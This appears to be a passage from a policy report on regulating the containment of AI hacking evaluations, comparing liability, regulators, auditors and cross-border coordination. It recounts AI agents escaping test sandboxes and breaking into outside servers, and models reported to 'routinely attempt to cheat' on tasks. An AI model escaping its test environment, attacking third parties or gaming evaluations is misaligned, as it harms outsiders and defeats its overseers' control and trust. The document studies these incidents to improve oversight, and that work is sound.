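A developer that spends an extra month securing its test environment delays its own work, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its model releases. A rival with looser tests could release first. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies have asked the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Their concern was the speed of development in general, but their request fits the view that companies find it hard to slow down alone.

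Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused any of the 2026 failures. AISI sells no models and wasn't competing with anyone, but it still left the internet connection open. Developers also have selfish reasons to avoid escapes, which have brought OpenAI a lawsuit, several investigations and a pause in training. Commercial pressure probably weakens containment, but removing that pressure wouldn't prevent an honest misjudgement like AISI's.

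A binding standard could also protect careful testers. Suppose two contractors bid for the same work, and one charges more because it builds a fresh environment for every test and has staff watch each run. A customer who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper one. A binding standard would stop the careless contractor from winning work by skipping these precautions. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. They were writing about automating AI research, but the same principle applies to tests.

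They also warn against regulation that concentrates power in a few companies, which is a reasonable worry here. OpenAI has already paid to rebuild its research systems, so a rule requiring similar work would cost it little and a new competitor a great deal. A national rule also would not stop foreign testers from undercutting domestic ones. The argument for a rule is strongest for contractors who serve the same developers under the same law.

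Advocates of binding rules also point out that the main voluntary improvements to containment came after agents had attacked outsiders, despite earlier warning signs. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote a week after the company's disclosure that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. LawAI notes that METR had reported months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A company can also abandon a voluntary improvement when attention moves on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, warned that many leading developers were quietly walking back safety commitments, KQED reports.

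Supporters of voluntary agreements answer that a public promise has some legal force. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the September White House accord, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke it. Companies can also adapt their controls quickly and choose auditors without waiting for a government licence. Cato still questions how long voluntary rules can last.

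The threat of punishment may deter a company from lying about its sandbox, but it does less to stop it from changing its promise. Irregular didn't sign the accord, so it made no promise under it. Governments can weaken rules too, as the US Department of Energy did with its internal nuclear safety orders, but a legislature would have to repeal a statute in public.

### What governments and developers want

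AISI said in October that it wants to help develop best practice and does not seek to mandate requirements. That fits the UK government's approach, which prefers to let regulators respond flexibly and avoid "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". AISI also has a practical reason to be careful, because it gets new models through voluntary agreements with developers.

The US administration prefers voluntary measures. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* notes that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". Since the escapes, federal agencies have published their ten voluntary practices and the White House has arranged its accord. Some industries that agents might attack also favoured this approach, at least before July. Salivio (2026), in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*, reports that trade associations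 from sectors including energy, finance and healthcare asked in May for voluntary practices covering AI development and testing. Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, asks whether the voluntary scheme for testing models could become coercive in practice. A developer that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

Australia, by contrast, announced on 10 November that it would legislate, though its advice on test environments is still only guidance. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies with the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The announcement included no draft law and did not specify which companies would be covered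 or whether the security controls would include containment of tests.

Developers have accepted some binding regulation, but their proposals mostly concern models. Anthropic's chief executive wants mandatory tests, Google DeepMind's chief executive wants an industry-funded testing body, and OpenAI wants some government purchases to depend on meeting safety requirements. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice but later signed the White House accord. None of the four has published a proposal for a binding containment standard that would also cover contractors and government institutes.

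### Objections that better drafting could meet

Binding rules may lock in practices that would otherwise change within months. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as saying it expects them to evolve. If a legislature had copied the guidelines into law that week, testers might soon have been spending money on measures that no longer worked and, worse, treating those measures as all they had to do.

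A general duty with technical standards that an agency updates would avoid this. The Australian plan, for example, would require companies to respond to new standards as technology changes. Some measures will also stay useful however capable the agent becomes, such as checking that a supposedly offline machine really is offline. But agencies miss deadlines, as they did with the US policy on gain-of-function research. A containment law should therefore specify a strict default, such as a sealed environment, that applies when the agency has not kept the standard up to date.

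The burden on small evaluators and universities is a more serious problem, because it could reduce independent testing and leave developers to judge their own models. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged their work. Costly audits would give a university another reason to give up testing. Research on dangerous microbes may be a precedent, since scientists published fewer papers per dollar after Congress tightened the rules.

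The cost to small testers depends on which tests need the expensive measures. A university that tests weak models would face few requirements under a tiered standard, and AISI already gives away its testing software. The Indian Express reports that, the day before OpenAI published its guidelines, Nvidia offered an open-source platform for keeping agents inside their sandboxes. Governments could also pay for shared facilities for riskier tests, as the US did for malware research. But governments shouldn't exempt testers just for being small, because a powerful agent with an open connection can do as much damage from a university as from OpenAI.

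Klyman and colleagues propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It would help a researcher whom a developer threatens to sue for finding flaws in its model, but it should not excuse one whose agent breaks into somebody else's server.

A certificate could also create false confidence. Anthropic already believed that Irregular's environment was offline, and a certificate would have given it another reason not to check. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If developers can't yet write a rigorous safety case, official approval of one is only weak evidence of safety.

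To keep certificates from causing overconfidence, a standard can limit each one to one configuration and one attacking model, and still require customers to run their own checks. Testers were overconfident in 2026 even without certificates, so this risk is a weak reason to have no standard at all.

### Objections to any binding rule

Penalties give testers a reason to disclose less. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its own records, but a tester that faced a fine for every breach might decide not to look. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian announcement did not limit how the government could use information from incident reports. However, a government review released the same day recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses.

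A good law would punish hiding an escape more heavily than the escape itself and protect reports of near misses, as NIH's draft policy on biosafety does. Companies would still have some reason to conceal escapes, because even a protected report may tell a victim whom to sue. But voluntary disclosure has not worked very well either. For example, OpenAI was late to disclose a breach of a government health website, and the Australian government called its disclosure inadequate.

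Testing may also move abroad, since developers can rent the computers for a cyber evaluation in many countries. A country with slow or expensive rules could lose the tests and the expertise that comes with them, while agents abroad could still attack its companies. Britain is especially exposed because it has no major developer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic gave nobody outside the US access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold other new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing the latest models by October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

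These events show that testing can move quickly, but it moved because the US government wanted to test the models first, not because of containment rules. To avoid American rules, a US developer would have to move staff and unreleased models overseas, which would probably cost more than keeping a sandbox closed. A country can also apply its rules to any company that sells models there, wherever it tests them, as Australia plans to do. Australia's rules would then cover OpenAI but not a foreign contractor with no Australian customers. The objection is therefore strong against a costly rule in a small market but fairly weak against a cheap rule in the US.

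The harm so far may also be too small to justify a new law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the rhetoric about models running amok "very overblown" in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026). She described the incident as a test inside a sandbox that people had noticed and caught, though she thought it was important and wanted to know how to prevent another. Even campaigners quoted by Common Dreams concede that the harms have been limited, but they attribute this to luck.

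Bogen spoke in July, before most of the details were public, and Hugging Face, not OpenAI, noticed the attack. In several of the 2026 cases, the harm stayed small because outsiders were alert or the agent had a narrow aim, and testers can't rely on either next time. Still, the modest harm is a good reason to start with cheap requirements and be slower to impose expensive ones.

### Would the threat of damages be enough?

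Some lawyers think existing liability law can deal with AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, concluded that English courts could extend established principles to accidental harm from AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Liability*. A developer that created a "source of danger" might have to pay damages. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability, but the victims of an escaped agent usually have no contract with the tester. The taskforce was also considering who should pay after an accident, which is a different question from whether the prospect of paying makes testers careful enough to prevent one.

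In principle, liability can give testers a reason to take suitable precautions without a binding standard. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. A tester that had to pay for all the harm it caused would make a similar comparison, and it knows more about its own systems than a regulator does.

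Suppose stronger containment costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of an escape from 5% to 1%, and an escape would cause $10 million of harm. The stronger containment prevents $400,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. If the tester had to pay for all the harm from every escape, it would save $400,000 in damages on average and would buy the containment. But if victims identified the tester and won damages for only 30% of escapes, it would save just $120,000 and would be better off not buying it. If courts also compensated only a quarter of each loss, the saving would fall to $30,000.

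The tester's wealth also matters. A firm with assets of $3 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it at most $120,000 even if every victim sued. Courts could try to make up for undetected escapes by awarding more than the actual loss, which at a 30% detection rate would mean about $33 million for each $10 million loss. OpenAI could pay that, but a small contractor might go bankrupt. Insurance would help only if it were compulsory and insurers charged careless testers more.

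All three weaknesses are realistic for cyber evaluations:

- **Undetected intrusions.** At least two of Claude's victims had not noticed the break-in. Blanchette adds that a small business might have neither the tools to notice an intrusion nor the records to reconstruct it.
- **Diffuse harm.** Claude's malicious package ran on 15 systems. An owner who loses an afternoon checking a server is unlikely to hire a lawyer, even if the total cost to all the owners is large.
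- **Losses beyond a firm's assets.** A small evaluator can run a model powerful enough to cause far more damage than it could ever pay for.

Keith Porcaro wants to make it easier for victims to win claims. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), he proposes treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, for which American law makes the person responsible pay for the damage however careful they were. Juries would no longer have to decide what containment was reasonable. He would also let victims recover the full amount from either the company hosting a model or the one using it, in case one of them couldn't pay.

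Strict liability of this kind would make lawsuits simpler, but victims would still have to discover the intrusion and identify the tester. American courts also usually limit it to physical harm, so it might not cover the clean-up costs of a company like Hugging Face. And it would give testers at least as much reason to hide an escape as a fine would, so the objection that penalties discourage disclosure applies to lawsuits too.

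The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than the regulator does, and that regulation works better when those people might avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Both conditions apply to tests of AI hacking ability, which is a reason to use both liability and regulation. A containment standard would cover escapes that never reach a court. Liability would give testers a reason to fix weaknesses the standard missed, provided that compliance did not protect them from being sued.

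### Disagreements about facts

Nobody knows how often AI models escape from hacking tests. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) says that rogue agents breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the US and Australia in 2026, but that total is not limited to cyber evaluations. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need the number of test runs with an open connection, which they still lack.

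The burden of containment is just as uncertain. OpenAI's new requirements also include alignment checks and safety reviews, so better sandboxes may account for only part of the delay to its releases. AISI presumably spent much of its two-month pause on one-off changes. Testers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the staff hours, equipment costs and delays that each measure adds.

These gaps matter less for cheap measures. If an escape causes $10 million of harm, a check that costs $1,000 per use pays for itself by preventing one escape in every 10,000 uses. A testing environment that costs $1 million per use has to prevent one in every ten uses. A government could therefore require the check now, but the case for requiring the more expensive environment depends on evidence that only testers have.

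### Disagreements about acceptable risk

People also disagree about how much risk testers may impose on outsiders, so better data would not end the argument. One view is that a test is acceptable if it prevents more harm than it causes, whoever suffers the harm. On that view, learning that a model is too dangerous to release might justify an occasional breach. Blanchette's principle of authorisation leads to the stricter view that a test's usefulness does not entitle a company to put a stranger's servers at risk, even if the company pays for the damage later.

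The British rule for chemical plants falls between these views. An operator can skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent, so the operator sometimes has to spend more than the expected harm would justify. The same test would suit cyber evaluations, because developers gain most of the commercial benefit and outsiders have no say. Deciding how disproportionate the cost must be would remain a political choice.

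Commentators also disagree about which harms should count. EFF wants laws to address harms that have already happened, while the organisations that wrote to the Senate also worry about catastrophe. Fist and colleagues would limit intervention to activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. A cyber evaluation might not qualify if judged only by the damage to Hugging Face, which rebuilt its machines. It would be more likely to qualify if legislators also considered what a more capable agent could do after the same escape.

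## Who would write, inspect and enforce the standard?

Someone has to write a containment standard, approve the tests that need permission, inspect test sites, investigate incidents and impose penalties. Writing the standard takes detailed knowledge of how agents get out of sandboxes, which people mostly gain by running cyber evaluations. Imposing penalties takes legal power over testers and enough independence from them to use it. In the US, the UK, the EU and Australia, the public bodies that know most about these tests have almost no power over testers, and some of these bodies run such tests themselves.

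### The United States

NIST is the obvious body to write an American standard because it houses the government's AI testing centre. The centre changed its name after President Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISSI also worked on October's ten voluntary practices, according to NIST.

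NIST usually leaves the final text of a standard to industry. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes how one group in NIST's AI consortium prepares "zero drafts", early versions that go into a process led by the private sector. This brings in testers' knowledge, but it also lets the companies that would have to follow a standard help decide how strict it is. None of the consortium's six groups deals with test containment.

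CAISI is in no condition to carry out inspections. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that its annual budget is about one-eighth of AISI's and that it has stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months. NIST's director has run the centre since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Answering to the White House may make it hard for the centre to stop a test that the president wants finished, though some people think the arrangement could bring it more money and attention.

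The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is better at handling break-ins. It can issue binding directives on the security of civilian federal agencies' systems, so it is one of the few bodies that could give CAISSI orders. But those directives protect the government's own systems, and CISA has no similar power over OpenAI or Irregular. It also lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

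The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories could host dangerous tests, since some of them already run computers with no outside connection. But the department has no authority over private testers, and it works with AI developers on its own research. It also secretly rewrote nuclear safety orders, which is another reason not to make it the inspector.

State regulators are the most clearly independent and, for now, have the most useful powers. California's attorney general can sue, and New York's RAISE Act sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks' cybersecurity. Neither state runs its own cyber evaluations, so both would have to hire or borrow people who can examine a sandbox.

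Federal penalties could come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has treated weak data security as an unfair business practice. It could make the same argument about a weak sandbox, but it would have to show that substantial injury to consumers was likely. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days, or until about the start of February, to study incident reporting and how agencies could respond better with their existing powers.

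### The United Kingdom

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has already done much of an inspector's work. Its red team tests the monitors that AI companies use internally. In early July 2026, AISI described using AI models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Less than three weeks later, its agents reached real people through a connection that staff had opened on purpose, so a search for misconfigurations would not have flagged it.

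AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised technical tools for regulation, and writing a standard would fit that role. Enforcing one would be a bigger change. AISI relies on developers for access to their models, and it doesn't always get much time to test them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer might offer even less time to an institute that could fine it, unless the law made access compulsory.

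The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar reason to stay out of enforcement. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and companies tell it about breaches partly because it doesn't punish them. It could advise investigators but leave the investigating to them.

Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can enter a workplace, demand documents, stop dangerous work and prosecute, which AISI and the NCSC cannot do. British employers must already protect outsiders from health and safety risks, but hacking into a software company rarely endangers anyone's health. Parliament would therefore have to extend HSE's remit or give similar powers to a new inspectorate. HSE has experience of judging safety cases but would need to recruit AI specialists. The Indian Express reports that AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them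 turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

### The European Union and Australia

The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining all three jobs. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines. But the AI Act gives it no express power to inspect a test site unannounced, and its powers don't cover contractors. It relies on contractors for some of its expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help it evaluate models for dangers that included hacking. The AI Office could end up buying tests from firms whose sandboxes its own rules ought to cover.

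ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives advice and drafts certification schemes, but it can't fine testers. EU law also makes it responsible for a platform where makers of digital products report flaws that attackers are exploiting, so it could plausibly run a similar one for escapes. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards for the AI Act. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The two bodies missed their deadlines for the Act's first standards, which is a reason to start with the Code of Practice.

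The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the most relevant official advice, but it can't make private testers follow it. Australian law also restricts how regulators can use what a company tells the directorate about a cyber incident. This restriction encourages companies to report incidents, so it would make little sense to have the directorate enforce the standard against them. The new regulator that Australia has announced would be better placed to carry out inspections and impose penalties.

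| Body | Power over testers | Skill and resources | Concern about independence | Job it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | None | Skilled, but $10 million a year and no permanent head | Runs tests; reports informally to the White House | Writing |
| CISA | Only over civilian federal systems | Strong on break-ins; fewer staff since 2025 | Part of the executive branch | Helping investigators |
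| Energy Department laboratories | None over private testers | Isolated computers | Work with AI developers | Hosting tests |
| US state regulators | Lawsuits and fines | Little experience of AI tests | Few ties to testers | Penalties |
| AISI | None | About 100 staff, £360 million | Runs tests and has had an incident | Writing |
| NCSC | None | Strong on cybersecurity | Works closely with AISI | Helping investigators |
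| HSE | Strong, but only for health and safety | Experienced inspectors, little AI expertise | Part of government, but runs no AI hacking tests | Inspection and approval |
| EU AI Office | Strong, but only over providers | Partly relies on contractors | May buy tests from firms it should check | Penalties |
| ENISA | None | General cybersecurity | Few ties to testers | Receiving incident reports |
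| CEN and CENELEC | None | Experts from member organisations | Many experts work for companies | Writing |
| Australian Signals Directorate | None | Strong on cybersecurity | Relies on companies' trust | Writing |

### When the rule-maker is also a tester

AISI would be a natural author of a British standard, but it would also be one of the first organisations bound by it. It could write its own practices into the rules or classify its own incidents as minor. It might also be lenient with its partners. For example, AISI has published research with Irregular and would find it awkward to rule that Irregular's test environment didn't meet the standard. CAISI would face the same conflict in the US.

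AISI's conduct after its incident was better than this suspicion implies. It told GitHub, and within about a week it published an account admitting its misjudgement. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called AISI "a good group" and approved of the lessons it had drawn. But the software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Even an honest organisation can overlook a risk that its whole field treats as normal, so someone who didn't share the field's assumptions about internet access should have reviewed AISI's decision beforehand.

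One remedy is a separate inspectorate. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A British inspectorate could borrow staff from AISI, provided they did not inspect their own former teams.

Separation alone would not give the inspectorate power over a government institute. British law generally prevents HSE from prosecuting government departments, so it issues a formal reprimand called a Crown censure instead. The Ministry of Defence received one after three soldiers died on a training march in 2013. AISI belongs to a department, so a containment law would have to say what happens when AISI breaks it. A fine would only move public money between government accounts, so suspending AISI's permission to run dangerous tests would be a stronger penalty.

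Outside review is quicker because it needs no new law. In August, AISI said it planned to have METR review its incident independently and that the two were still agreeing on the scope. In late November, AISI's list of posts included its own follow-up studies but no METR review. METR has the skill to do such a review, but it can see only what the organization under review shows it. Its OpenAI investigation did not cover the company's handling of the incident. A review of AISI would be more convincing if its scope were public and included managers' decisions, and if METR were free to publish what it found.

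An independent accident investigator would have more power than METR. It would also have less reason to protect anyone than a regulator investigating failures it should have prevented. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but can't fine airlines, and its findings on probable cause can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people risk less by being candid. The board also lets manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts, which brings in knowledge but gives companies with a stake in the findings a role in the investigation. An investigator of AI accidents would also have to use developers' experts, since few outsiders could interpret a developer's logs.

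Such a body needs protection in law. The US Cyber Safety Review Board sharply criticized Microsoft's security in a 2024 report. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. Australia set up its Cyber Incident Review Board by statute in 2024 to examine serious incidents without assigning blame.

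An investigator is the cheapest lasting remedy, because even 2026 produced few escapes that would need a full inquiry. But an investigator starts work only after outsiders have been harmed. If the law requires approval for the most dangerous tests, AISI cannot approve its own, so a separate inspectorate would be needed. AISI could still draft the technical rules, and a regulator could consult the public and then decide whether to adopt them.

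### Private checkers and who pays them

Governments could leave much of the inspection to accredited auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", Hindustan Times reports. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

Auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they check also chooses and pays them, because a strict auditor may lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in a 2013 study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random group of factories, they had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and they sent other inspectors to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the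 factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the study does not show how much the payment mattered on its own. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than the security of a sandbox.

A similar fund for AI could charge every tester that runs high-risk evaluations, and the regulator could choose the auditors. Finding enough independent auditors would be hard. The people best able to attack a sandbox often work for firms that sell cyber evaluations, and an auditor might later want the developer it audits as a customer. A regulator could bar firms from auditing recent clients or competitors, but in such a small field that might leave nobody qualified. Public inspectors could handle those cases.

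Auditors are also a security risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry secrets between them, and that a malicious one could misuse a model that lacks safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, examined how to secure evaluators' access. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the report found no common framework for granting that access. Containment audits should be easier to secure than audits of the model itself, because the auditor needs the network settings, the logs and a chance to attack the sandbox, but usually not the weights or training data.

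Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer for months instead of visiting occasionally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Plant operators fund the commission through compulsory fees, but the commission employs the inspectors and the operators can't replace them. An evaluator who stays at a developer's invitation has less protection against being replaced.

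OpenAI staff let the run continue after the June alert, and a resident inspector would have needed the authority to stop it. Resident inspectors would be too expensive for small contractors, which would need unannounced visits instead.

Internal committees like those used in biosafety cost less and are suited to approving routine tests. A developer's committee could include security specialists and at least two outsiders, and exclude anyone working on the model under test. Its members would still know that refusing a test might delay a release, so a regulator should see the committee's decisions and approve the most dangerous tests itself. The committee should also name a safety officer who can stop a test without the committee's approval, because a group that meets once a month can't respond to an escape at night.

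Insurers have a better financial reason to be honest, because they pay if the sandbox fails. In most US states, insurers' inspectors can carry out legally required boiler inspections. But escaped agents don't have a long claims record like that of boilers, so insurers have less reason to pay for good sandbox inspections.

### Tests that cross borders

Suppose an American developer hires an Israeli contractor to test an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a German company. The German authorities can investigate the damage, but the logs are in Israel and the people who designed the test may be in California. Each country can argue that the failure happened somewhere else. AISI's incident also crossed borders, since a British institute was testing American models that acted on an American platform.

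Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must keep a contact point open at all hours and be able to preserve data at another member's request, so that investigators can collect evidence quickly. But the convention serves criminal investigations, and an AI's unintended escape from a test may not be a crime. Regulators would need a similar agreement for safety inquiries.

Suing a foreign government institute is harder still. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because part of the wrong took place abroad. If AISI's agents harmed an American, the same rule could block a suit in US courts, and the victim might have to sue in England.

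The simplest answer is to make the developer responsible for containment wherever a contractor runs its tests. A US or EU regulator could then penalise the developer without sending inspectors to Israel. The developer's contract with the contractor should also give the regulator access to the test logs. This approach wouldn't help with open-weight models, which firms can test without a contract with the developer.

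Countries could investigate AI escapes much as they investigate plane crashes. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the plane can each send a representative. After an AI escape, the country that hosted the test could lead, because it can secure the machines. If that country's government ran the test, another country should lead. The victim's country should always have a representative, since it has the least reason to excuse the tester.

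### What the network of AI institutes could do

The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK coordinates, could agree on minimum practice faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged it to seek consensus on safety practices before its first meeting. The network issued its first guidance in July 2026, the month of the escapes. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that this guidance leaves out tests of agents and red-team testing, so it does not cover the tests that went wrong.

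A second document could set a few minimum requirements for every member's own tests: prove isolation before the run, monitor it live and keep the logs out of the agent's reach. Members already need common rules when they work together, as AISI and the American centre did on a joint evaluation of Kimi K3. The network has also begun to discuss what evaluators should publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust the results. Evaluators could also describe how they contained the test.

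If countries accepted one another's inspections, a contractor would not need a separate one for every country it works with. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) do this for chemical safety data, accepting studies from laboratories that another member's inspectors monitor. They also review one another's inspection systems. For cyber evaluations, countries should recognise one another's inspectors rather than certificates for particular sandboxes, which soon go out of date. They also need to agree on a minimum standard of inspection, or testers will go to whichever country inspects least.

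Prompt notice of incidents may be the easiest part to agree on. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others without delay if a nuclear accident could affect them. The AI network could set up a contact list and a deadline for notice of 24 hours from discovery. Irregular said it timed its public statement so that it and others could finish their disclosures. Waiting can be sensible for publication, but victims and other customers using the same environment need a private warning sooner.

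The network can't compel any of this. China is not a member, though testers in many countries use its open-weight models, and the American member has stopped publishing. Several members also run cyber evaluations, so the conflict of interest at AISI would recur if they only reviewed one another. Including regulators and independent security experts in the reviews would reduce that conflict, as would publishing the results even when a member failed.
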